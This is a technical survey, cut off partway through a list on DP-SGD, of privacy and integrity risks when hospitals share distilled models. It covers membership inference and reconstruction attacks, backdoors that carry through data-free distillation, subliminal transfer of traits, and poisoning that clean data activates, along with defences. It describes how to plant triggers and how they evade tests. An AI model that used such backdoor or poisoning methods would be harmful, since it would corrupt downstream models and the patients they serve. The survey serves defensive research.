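In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) divided each of four datasets into two parts. They trained a teacher on one part, used it to give soft labels to the other, and trained a student on those labels. They then tried to identify the teacher's training records from the student. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Wikipedia text, and two tables, Purchase-100 and Texas-100, the second of which describes hospital stays. For CIFAR-10, the teacher had 30,000 images and the student had 14,725, after the researchers removed 5,275 duplicates to keep copies of the teacher's images out of the student's set.

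The attack adapts the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021. An attacker with data similar to the source's trains many models, half of them with the candidate record and half without it. The score for the record's correct label tends to be higher in the models that trained on it. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group of scores and checks which curve better fits the score from the model under attack. Suppose the scores average 6 with the record and 3 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5.5 is then about 20 times as likely with the record as without it. In the strongest version, the attacker imitates the whole process by training many teachers and distilling a student from each.

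Distillation lowered the attack's average success, but very unevenly across records. For 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on Purchase-100 and 4 on Texas-100. These may include records that the attack could hardly detect even in the teacher, for which accuracy had little room to fall. But records that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to be easier to detect in the student, and for many of them the attack worked almost as well on the student as on the teacher.

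The researchers could tell with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data, using only the predictions for ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds, and the rest showed other things in similar reds. Training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to predict a bird for reddish images, and this tendency carried over into the labels used to train the student. Similarly, training on the record of a young patient with an unusual combination of diagnoses who returned as an emergency could raise the teacher's risk estimates for similar patients elsewhere.

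The parrot was an unusually clear case. Across all CIFAR-10 records, the attack that used only predictions on other images found 0.1% of members when it wrongly flagged 0.01% of non-members. That is ten times better than guessing, but it misses 99.9% of members.

Jagielski and colleagues also found that the risk rose clearly when they put the duplicates back, so that some of the student's inputs nearly matched the teacher's records. Lowering the temperature of the soft labels from 4 to 0.1 cut the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives to about a quarter, with little change in accuracy.

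Distillation did little to protect the records used to train the student itself. Even attackers who had to train their own substitute for the teacher identified up to 1% of these records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If hospital B uses hospital A's model to label its own patients' records, trains a student on them and passes the student to hospital C, B's patients may be more exposed than A's.

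### The teacher sets the upper limit

A student can reveal no more about the teacher's records than the teacher can. Hospital B could use the teacher to label the inputs, train the student and run any attack that C might try. The best attack available to B is therefore at least as good as the best one available to C. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality:

I(R; S) ≤ I(R; L) ≤ I(R; T)

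R stands for the private records, T for the teacher, L for its labels and S for the student. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds only if the private records affect the student solely through the teacher. If the source also supplies statistics computed from its records, or if the student's inputs include some of those records, the student has another source of information.

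The limit applies to the best possible attack, and a particular attack can still work better on a student than on the labels used to train it. Jagielski and colleagues had more success attacking the students than attacking the labels alone, although the students contained no additional information about the teacher's records. Training a student seems to combine faint traces from many labels into a signal that is easier to detect. A failed attack on a set of labels is therefore weak evidence that a student trained on them will be safe.

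Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 pairs of language models and concluded that teachers protect their training data better than students do. This would not contradict the inequality, because they ran the same simple attacks on both models and did not look for the best attack on each. The evidence is also weak. The difference between teacher and student could have been chance in all but ten comparisons, and the teacher did better in seven of those ten. They also chose the attacks' thresholds at random, and some attacks were right only about 10% of the time. Such low accuracy does not indicate protection, because an attacker could reverse the answers and be right about 90% of the time.

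How close a student can come to the limit depends largely on its labels. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random inputs with random labels, which a teacher can only memorise. In one small example with three classes, they trained a student on 60% of the teacher's training inputs and tested it on the other 40%. The student got about 30% of these right when trained on hard labels, which is no better than guessing, and about 50% when trained on the teacher's soft labels. The soft labels for some memorised records therefore revealed information about the others.

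In other experiments, students recovered all the held-out labels. This can happen, for example, when the teacher is a logistic regression with 1,600 features and no constant term. Each soft label then gives the exact value of a weighted sum of the features, which is one linear equation in the 1,600 unknown weights, so 1,600 independent inputs determine every weight. The student becomes an exact copy of the teacher and reveals everything the teacher would. The equations work for any independent inputs, so this could also happen with synthetic instances.

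The leak was larger at high temperatures, as it was in Jagielski and colleagues' tests. In an arithmetic task, a student trained at temperature 10 on enough of the teacher's memorised examples answered all the held-out examples correctly. At temperature 0.1, the labels were nearly hard and the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher. Soft labels can carry memorised facts because of the same property that makes them useful to a hospital with few records.

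### Synthetic inputs and mislabelled records

Data-free distillation seems to offer better protection, because the student sees no real data. Zhao and Zhang (2025) tested it in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, using Fang and colleagues' fast method, in which a generator uses the teacher to make the student's training images. They also tested three other ways of replacing the private training set.

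The researchers picked 500 CIFAR-10 images to audit and gave them wrong labels, to represent the most vulnerable records in a dataset. A network can fit an image of a frog labelled "truck" only by memorising it, so its behaviour on that image depends strongly on whether the image was in the training data. For each method, the researchers trained 32 models. Each audit image was in the training data for 16 of them, and the other 49,500 images were in the training data for all 32. They ran LiRA on the final models only. For comparison, they also trained two models with differential privacy, tuned for different levels of accuracy.

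The fourth column of the table applies each rate to 5,000 members who are as exposed as the mislabelled images. In every case, the attack would wrongly flag five of 5,000 equally exposed non-members.

| How the final model learned | Test accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Members found out of 5,000 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the private records, with no protection | 94.78% | 100.00% | 5,000 | 1.0 |
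| On a selected subset of the private records | 92.57% | 72.94% | 3,647 | 2.9 |
| By data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2,169 | 2.9 |
| On images from a diffusion model adapted to the private records | 82.64% | 12.65% | 633 | 385.4 |
| On a distilled dataset that started from public images | 80.42% | 0.18% | 9 | 39.7 |
| With differential privacy, tuned for high accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% | 466 | 1.9 |
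| With differential privacy, tuned for medium accuracy | 83.26% | 0.40% | 20 | 0.4 |

The unprotected model shows roughly what hospital B could learn from a teacher, and the data-free student shows what clinic C could learn. Distillation more than halved the number of members found, but C would still correctly identify 2,169 people and wrongly accuse only five, making 99.8% of its accusations correct. The more accurate of the two private models was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the data-free student and exposed less than a quarter as many members.

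Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the four alternatives offers a better trade-off than differential privacy. The distilled dataset had a lower true-positive rate than either private model, but it had the lowest accuracy in the table and took about 100 times as long as the medium-accuracy private model. The lowest rates are also imprecise, because 500 images and 32 models give only 8,000 non-member cases, so the threshold depends on about eight false positives.

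Differential privacy limits how well membership inference can work. A true-positive rate of 9.31% at 0.1% false positives against the private models therefore also implies that their formal guarantee is no tighter than an ε of about 4.5.

The synthetic images leaked information without resembling the private ones. Zhao and Zhang compared one synthetic image with a mislabelled private image and found little visual similarity, with a score of 0.17 on a scale where identical images score 1. Yet the teacher's class scores for the two images had a correlation of nearly 0.999. The generator had found an input that produced the same response as the memorised image, and the student learned to copy that response. Checking that no synthetic patient resembles a real one would not detect this leak.

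The wrong labels reached the final model when the diffusion model generated each new image from a private image and kept that image's label. When it generated images from text alone, the attack did little better than guessing. But the diffusion model had been trained on a huge public collection before it was given any private images, so the result may not apply to a generator that a hospital trains from scratch on its own scans.

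### Distilled datasets

An institution could send a distilled dataset, a small set of synthetic images optimised for training, instead of a model. Zhao and Zhang tested four methods of making one, each with 1,000 images per class, and varied the images each method started from. The table leaves out combinations that produced much less accurate models.

| Method | Starting images | Test accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
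|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.33% | 18.02% |
| Distribution matching | Random noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching | Public images of the same classes | 75.00% | 0.18% |
| Gradient matching | Private | 84.43% | 17.74% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Private | 81.81% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Public images of the same classes | 80.42% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | Private | 84.54% | 1.29% |

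Nearly all the leakage came from private images used as starting points. With distribution matching, the attack found 88.89% of the mislabelled images that had served as starting points and 0.16% of those that had not. About one private image in five was a starting point, which accounts for the overall rate of 18%.

The low rates for trajectory matching can be misleading, because its synthetic images looked almost the same as the private images they started from. A hospital that prepared its file this way could pass a membership inference test, which attacks a model trained on the file, and still publish scans that anyone who opened the file could recognise. The same concern applies to the one-shot scheme from 2024 in which each compressed image begins as an encoding of a real one.

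Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported far higher leakage in *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026). Their attacker trains a model on the published file and uses the outputs of all its layers to decide whether an image was in the original data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified up to 77.6% of the original images on CIFAR-10. For DATM with 1,000 images per class, it identified between 71.0% and 77.6%, compared with Zhao and Zhang's 1.29%.

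Part of the difference may come from the design of the experiment. The researchers distilled 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained the attack using the other 20% as "member" examples, although those images were not used in the distillation. Their outside data came from CINIC-10, a related collection that includes images from ImageNet. If the non-member examples came from there, the attack could have scored well by recognising which collection an image belonged to. The attack also produced images, which the researchers counted as recovered samples if a model trained on the real data assigned them to the intended class. This test shows that an image is typical of its class, but not that it matches anyone's record.

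### How much the worst cases show

Defenders of distillation can reply that the highest figures come from records chosen because they are easy to detect. An attacker also needs a copy of the record being tested and enough similar data to train comparison models. Distillation reduces the risk for the average record.

As the objection about worst cases implies, the 43.38% does not apply to a typical patient with a correct label, whose presence changes a model very little. But hospital tables contain miscoded outcomes and very unusual patients, and a network may have to memorise both. If 1% of a hospital's 4,000 patients were as exposed as the mislabelled images, clinic C could identify about 17 of those 40. Patients with rare diseases are likely to be among the most exposed, and exposure may also harm them most. Jagielski and colleagues did not mislabel any records in their main tests and still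 found some that gained almost no protection.

An attacker needs a candidate record, which rules out anyone who knows nothing about the person, but an insurer, an employer or another hospital may know a great deal. Clinic C could also use its own patients' records as comparison data. The attack takes little computing for small models. Jagielski and colleagues trained nearly 30,000 networks for their CIFAR-10 experiments in less than a week on one GPU.

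Two studies of language models support the claim about averages. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat their training text word for word. They trained a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages, and distilled a student with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher did so for 0.33% of passages, the student for 0.07%, and a model of the student's size trained on the same passages without distillation for 0.17%.

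The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. Most of what the student memorised was text that was easy for all three models, such as highly repetitive passages. With two other families of models, the student again memorised less than a third as much as the ordinary model. This is good evidence that distillation filters out much of a large model's memorised text, even though the student trained directly on the private passages, which hospital B's student would not do. But a model can reveal that a record was in its training data without being able to reproduce it.

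Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested six distillation methods against seven membership inference attacks. They divided 11,000 instructions and answers equally into a private set for the teacher and a "public" set for the student. They report that the best attack's AUC against the largest GPT-2 student was 69% of its AUC against the teacher. That ratio overstates the leak because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The drop from 0.98 to about 0.68 removed more than 60% of the attack's advantage over guessing.

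The students leaked far less than the teachers at low false-positive rates. With false positives at 1%, the seven attacks found on average 18% of the GPT-2 teacher's members, but only about 1.6% of them through its students. For the OPT family, the figures were 37% and 1.8%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack on an OPT student would therefore flag 18 members and 10 non-members, so an attacker would learn little about any one person. Smaller students leaked less than larger ones but were also less accurate. The teacher's training data and the proxy data came from the same collection. A hospital's proxy data would resemble its patients' records less closely, so it might carry even less information about them.

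Both studies found more leakage when the student learned from text that the teacher had written. Borkar and colleagues counted the passages that only the teacher had memorised, and found that such a student inherited 2.7 times as many of them as a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Researchers call training on the teacher's text hard distillation. A hard label from a language model is an entire text, while in classification it is only the name of a class, so this result need not conflict with Behrens and Zdeborová's finding that soft labels carry more memorised information. If the teacher memorised a discharge note, it may write out part of it, and the student then trains on text from the patient's record.

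### Students that write their own answers

In newer methods, known as on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each question, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next word at every step. The teacher may also see a reference answer that the student never sees. A hospital could show only the teacher its confidential clinical annotations, so that they guide the student without appearing in its training text.

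In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student reveals which questions and answers the teacher used. They distilled five language models for each of three tasks: mathematics, medical questions and programming. Each test had 512 members and 512 non-members. Their attack samples new answers from the student and compares the student's probabilities with those of eight models trained without the candidate records. It looks for words to which the student assigns a higher probability than any of the eight do, because training on other records cannot easily explain the difference.

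| Medical questions, by student model | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 0.966 | 74.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.848 | 44.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.868 | 51.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.837 | 46.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 4, E2B version | 0.826 | 35.0% | 18.9% |

Older attacks would have made these students look safe. Checking the probability the student assigns to the reference answer gave AUCs between 0.530 and 0.553 on the medical questions. Over all 15 students, the average AUC was 0.875 for the new attack and 0.614 for the best older attack on each student. When the older attacks also used newly sampled answers, the best of them reached 0.826, so most of the improvement came from examining the student's sampled answers. The last column of the table is for an attacker who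 sees the student's text but not its probabilities. Hiding the probabilities roughly halved the success rate but did not prevent the leak.

The student trained on the questions from the private records, and only the answers were hidden, so these results do not show that a student can reveal records it has never seen any part of. The attacker also knows the candidate record's question and answer, the teacher, the student's starting model and the training settings. But the comparison data was fairly easy to replace. When the researchers trained the comparison models on a different mathematics collection, the AUC was still between 0.723 and 0.884. Medical questions written by another language model also worked.

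Training only a small set of added weights lowered the AUC for the smallest Qwen3 student on medical questions from 0.966 to 0.787. Adding differential privacy at ε ≈ 8 lowered it to 0.504, close to guessing, but training then raised the student's score on a medical exam by only 0.04 percentage points, compared with 3.98 without protection.

### Recovering whole records from weights

Membership inference starts with a candidate record. Reconstruction attacks try to recover the records themselves from a model's weights, with no candidate. They use the fact that training moves the weights in directions that depend on the training records. For some networks, the total change in the weights, Δθ, approximately satisfies

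Δθ ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

where ∇f(xᵢ) describes how the model's output for record xᵢ responds to a small change in each weight, and αᵢ is how much that record contributed. An attacker who knows the weights searches for records and contributions that make the two sides agree.

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) describes recovering 100 CIFAR-10 training images, ten from each class, from a two-layer network. It reports that a similar experiment produced copies that people could not tell from the originals. The network's last layer had about 1.2 million weights, four for every number in the training images. A hospital table with 4,000 patients and 20 features holds 80,000 numbers, so a network with 320,000 weights in its last layer would have the same ratio. The attack might still fail on the hospital's network, because recovering thousands of records may be much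 harder than recovering 100.

The attack also required the last layer's weights from before training. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) also works from the change in the weights, and proves that recovery is possible under certain conditions for networks of realistic, finite size. The server in federated averaging knows this change in every round because it sends out the starting weights. A hospital that trains a model from secret random weights and sends it once does not reveal those starting weights. But if it starts from a public pretrained model, as is common, anyone who receives the trained model can subtract the original weights to find the change.

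Earlier attacks needed just the final weights, but worked only on certain networks trained in particular ways. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) examines when the equations behind these attacks have a single solution. The true records always satisfy the equations if training has gone far enough, but other sets of inputs may too. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) studies an attacker who knows neither what the data look like nor how many records there are, and who therefore could not choose between such solutions. Hospital B knows more than this attacker, including that ages are whole numbers below about 110 and which laboratory values are plausible, and it has similar patients of its own for comparison.

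These attacks threaten A's patients mainly through B, which has the teacher's weights. If clinic C solved the same equations for the student, it would recover the student's training inputs, which are B's synthetic instances or public proxy data. If B had added its own patients' records to the student's training set, C might recover some of those instead.

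## What a received model can do to its receiver, from 2023

The attacks described so far threaten the people whose records trained the teacher. The receiving institution is also at risk because it cannot check the teacher's labels against the source's records. If the source often miscoded a diagnosis, the student will learn the error from the labels. Someone may also have planted behaviour in the teacher.

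In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) found that distillation affects some classes more than others, although overall accuracy often stays about the same. In their tests, higher temperatures made students fairer on two common measures of how a model treats different groups, sometimes fairer than the teacher. But higher temperatures also leaked more about the teacher's records in Jagielski and colleagues' tests, so raising the temperature to make a model fairer to the receiving hospital's patients may expose more about the source's patients.

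### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker plants one by adding the trigger to some training records and giving them a false label. For example, a source's model might predict "no return" for every patient whose record contains a certain unusual billing code. Tests on patients without the code would not reveal the backdoor.

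In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether backdoors survive distillation. They trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different trigger in 10% of its training images. The teachers classified between 90.5% and 93.9% of ordinary test images correctly. When an image contained the trigger, they gave the attacker's chosen class at least 94.3% of the time.

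The researchers then distilled the teachers on four kinds of input. When they used 10,000 clean images of the kind the teacher was trained on, the backdoors did not transfer to the student. The other inputs came from a generator trained against the teacher, a form of model inversion, and patches of a single large photograph. With each of these, three to eight of the ten triggers still worked on the student more than 90% of the time.

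The generator and the inversion method both search for inputs on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ. The student starts without the backdoor, so its outputs differ from the teacher's wherever a trigger appears, and the search can find triggers. The photograph patches were made without the teacher, yet distilling with them transferred backdoors too. Hong, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the teacher's soft labels can carry a backdoor even when nobody has put the trigger into the inputs.

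The defence Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD has two parts. The first shuffles the channels in the last few layers of copies of the teacher. Shuffling usually changes the prediction for an ordinary image because that prediction depends on many channels, but a backdoor trigger's effect often survives because it works through only a few. The defence therefore steers the generator away from images whose predicted class stays the same after shuffling. The second part searches for one small pattern that changes the student's output on most images, and trains the student to ignore it.

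The table gives the student's accuracy on ordinary images and how often the trigger worked.

| Trigger | Source of the inputs | Accuracy, no defence | Trigger worked | Accuracy with defence | Trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in the corner | Generator | 71.9% | 96.9% | 68.3% | 0.7% |
| Small square | Generator | 80.9% | 96.8% | 71.7% | 33.3% |
| Watermark | Generator | 82.7% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 22.5% |
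| Watermark | Inversion | 89.1% | 99.0% | 79.8% | 8.0% |
| Watermark | Photograph patches | 82.3% | 100% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

The defence added only 3% to the computing time in one test, but it always reduced accuracy somewhat, and several triggers still worked at least a fifth of the time. A receiving hospital would not know the trigger, so it could not measure how much of the backdoor remained. Triggers spread across the whole image mostly failed to transfer even without the defence.

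A hospital is much safer if it uses the teacher to label its own patients' records than if it relies on synthetic instances. This protection fails if the trigger already occurs in those records, as *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) warns for image models and *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) for language models.

### Teachers that resist distillation

The owner of a model may want to stop others from copying it. In non-transferable learning, the owner trains the model to classify one kind of input correctly and to give very different outputs for a second kind. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that using such a model as the teacher can ruin data-free distillation.

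Two common parts of generator training cause the problem. The teacher's batch-normalisation statistics describe a mixture of both kinds of input, so matching them pulls the synthetic instances towards the mixture. The generator is also trained to find inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. This pulls the instances further towards the second kind, because a student that has learned only the useful task disagrees with the teacher most on those inputs. The student then has to learn two conflicting tasks and may learn neither properly.

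In one experiment, the teacher read house numbers with 93.4% accuracy, and the second kind of input was photographs from CIFAR-10. Data-free distillation with NAYER produced a student with 6.4% accuracy, worse than guessing. An older method still produced a student with 89.1% accuracy, so the damage depends heavily on how the receiver generates its training examples.

The proposed remedy, ATEsc, sorts the synthetic instances by how easily a small perturbation changes the teacher's label. Useful instances tend to change label easily because they lie near the teacher's decision boundaries, while the misleading ones lie far from any boundary. Distilling only on the instances whose labels change easily raised the accuracy of NAYER's student from 6.4% to 91.2%. With CIFAR-10 as the useful task and digits as the second kind of input, accuracy rose from 10.6% to 70.4%, still far below the teacher's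 92.9%.

An attacker can use the same training method to plant a backdoor, using images that contain a trigger as the second kind of input. In one test, filtering alone then raised the student's accuracy from 10.0% to 80.8%, but the trigger still worked 97.5% of the time. The full version of ATEsc also trains the student to differ from the teacher on the discarded instances. This reduced the trigger's success to 34.6% on average, but the results varied so much between runs that the defence must have failed in some of them. Accuracy fell to 68.9%. The 2023 defence also performed poorly against these backdoors.

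### Traits in unrelated data

Backdoors and non-transferable teachers are deliberate, but a student can also acquire a teacher's traits without anyone intending it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described how this can happen in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), through data unrelated to those traits.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

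The effect can be very large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which one student model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time after training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model told to love cats.

Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues used handwritten digits and is closer to data-free distillation. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times with different random starts:

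1. They built a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning.
2. They trained a teacher to read digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. They gave a student the same starting weights as the teacher and trained it on 60,000 images of random noise, to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

The student was trained without any digits or digit labels, but it classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

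The teacher's training had changed the inner layers, which all 13 outputs share, so the meaningless outputs changed as well. Matching them pushed the student's inner layers in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this. For a student that trains by squared error, the core of the argument is short. Let Δ_T be the small change that one training step made to the teacher's weights, and Jₓ the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs for input x. The teacher's outputs have then moved by about JₓΔ_T. One step of training a student from the same starting weights to match them changes its weights by

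Δ_S = η Σₓ Jₓᵀ Jₓ Δ_T

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η Σₓ ‖Jₓ Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's step reduced its error on digits, a small step by the student does not increase that error and usually reduces it. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

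The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps pointed towards better digit reading 78% of the time, though only very slightly. When they removed this component from each step, the student's digit-reading accuracy fell to 10.1%, but it matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. They needed labelled digits to do this, and a receiver usually does not know which trait to look for.

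### What the replications found

Subliminal learning from number sequences does occur, but unreliably. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four language models, and none for a complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. They also found that the student's behaviour depended on the system prompt, the instruction given at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the prompt used in its training, but in only 0.9% under another.

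Nief and colleagues attributed the trait's transfer to LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In their tests, transfer peaked at a medium number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues corrected this result by tuning the size of the training steps separately for each set-up, and found that the fewest added weights gave the strongest transfer. Training the whole model could also transfer the trait, but needed far more data. Penalties on large weight changes, a common precaution against overfitting, also strengthened transfer.

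Researchers first believed that subliminal learning required teacher and student to start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with families of small language models that differ in only one or two respects. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median rise among them in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% passed and the median rise was 0.8 points, though a few rises were large, up to 61.1 points.

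Those students trained on the teacher's number sequences, which act as hard labels. With soft labels, students built from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was hardly hidden, because a language model's soft label gives a probability for every word, including the animal's name. Removing animal names from the training objective sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it between two models of different sizes.

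Subliminal learning can also transfer abilities. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. Training on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of students that shared the teacher's base model by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

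### Starting from a common base model

These results matter for hospitals that adapt the same public pretrained model. A shared starting point helps when institutions average their models' weights, but unrelated traits also transfer most strongly between models that share one.

Suppose hospital A has trained a language model on its discharge notes, and the model has learned to describe patients from one district as unreliable. Hospital B uses this model only to generate synthetic laboratory reports, checks that none mentions a district, and trains its own copy of the same base model on them. B's model may still describe those patients the same way. Nobody has tested this example, and the failure with complex beliefs suggests that such a trait might not transfer. But B could not rule out transfer by reading the reports, because the number sequences that passed on a preference for an animal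 contained no sign of that animal either.

Synthetic inputs that look like noise are no safer than structured ones. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that varied random inputs transferred a trait much better than structured data did.

### Poison that needs clean data

A hospital might test another hospital's synthetic data by training a model on it, find nothing wrong, and then mix the data with its own records. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing data can activate a backdoor that the test would miss.

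Researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these sequences alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined set answered 72.0% of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users'. Training longer on the 5,000 sequences alone had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many of Michael's sequences produced at most 4.0% German answers.

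The same thing happened with an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added, all labelled as 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The patch then made the classifier misread 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that share to 60.5%.

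Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael's name) always occur together, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which requires a smaller change to its weights, and this has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task show that the task does not call for German, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

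L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises L to 0.76.

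A receiving hospital's own records are likely to be clean examples of this kind, since they concern the same task in the same format. The trigger could be anything that appears only in the source's data, such as a local ward code. When a hospital combines synthetic data from several sources, one source's data can also provide the contrast that activates a fault in another's. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing the data, but have not tested this. Their experiments used small models and poisoned data they designed themselves. The regression model also does not explain why one of their language models learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without clean data.

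### What the receiver can check

The most useful check is to test the student on local records with known outcomes that were not used in training. This shows whether the student predicts better than a model trained without outside help, and would expose the collapse caused by a non-transferable teacher. The test has to use the final student, trained on the final mixture of data. But it can miss faults that affect few or none of the patients tested. If a fault affects one patient in a hundred, 300 test records contain about three such patients. A trigger that appears in none of the records has no effect on the result.

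A hospital with several teachers can compare their predictions for the same patients and examine the cases in which one teacher disagrees with the rest. Combining teachers can also weaken a backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) reports that triggers worked much less often as researchers merged more models, because most of the models did not share the planted behaviour. However, models from honest hospitals also disagree when their patients differ, and the dissenting model may come from the only hospital that has treated a rare disease. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), which uses distillation to defend federated learning against malicious participants, also describes such differences as a particular difficulty. Comparison misses any fault that the teachers share, such as one inherited from a common base model.

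Starting the student from different weights than the teacher greatly weakens subliminal learning from number sequences, though it may not help with soft labels. It does not stop ordinary errors or backdoors from transferring. In experiments by Hong, Zeng and colleagues, backdoor triggers transferred even though the student was a narrower network than the teacher and so could not have had the same starting weights.

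The receiver can also inspect the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying a subliminally acquired trait from the weights that LoRA added to a student model. For backdoors, the largest body of evidence comes from a programme of IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works best on small models, when the examiner has similar models for comparison. Searching for an input that acts as a trigger was arguably more successful but takes much more computing. Both approaches may also find "natural" trojans, which nobody planted but which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data.

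*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the attacker works only through false labels, a defender with the weights can reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor, given as many labelled examples of it as the attacker used. This result is more encouraging, but a receiving hospital will rarely have any such examples.

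Even if the hospital finds a backdoor, it may not be able to repair the model. Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. They recommend combining safeguards, including checking where a model came from, filtering its inputs and monitoring it continuously once it is in use.

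## Differential privacy and the legal test for a shared model, to 2026

The checks in the previous section protect the receiving institution, but the source institution has to protect its own patients before it sends anything. PATE offers a formal privacy guarantee through a noisy vote among many teacher models, but a hospital with a few thousand records may not want to divide them among hundreds of models. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a single model on all the records and adds the noise during training.

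### Clipping, noise and the running total

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of records. This is a list of numbers that gives, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would alter the model's error. A patient whose outcome the model gets badly wrong can have a very large gradient and move the weights more than many other patients together. DP-SGD limits this influence and then hides what remains of it:

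1. The hospital decides at random, separately for each record, whether to include it in the next batch.
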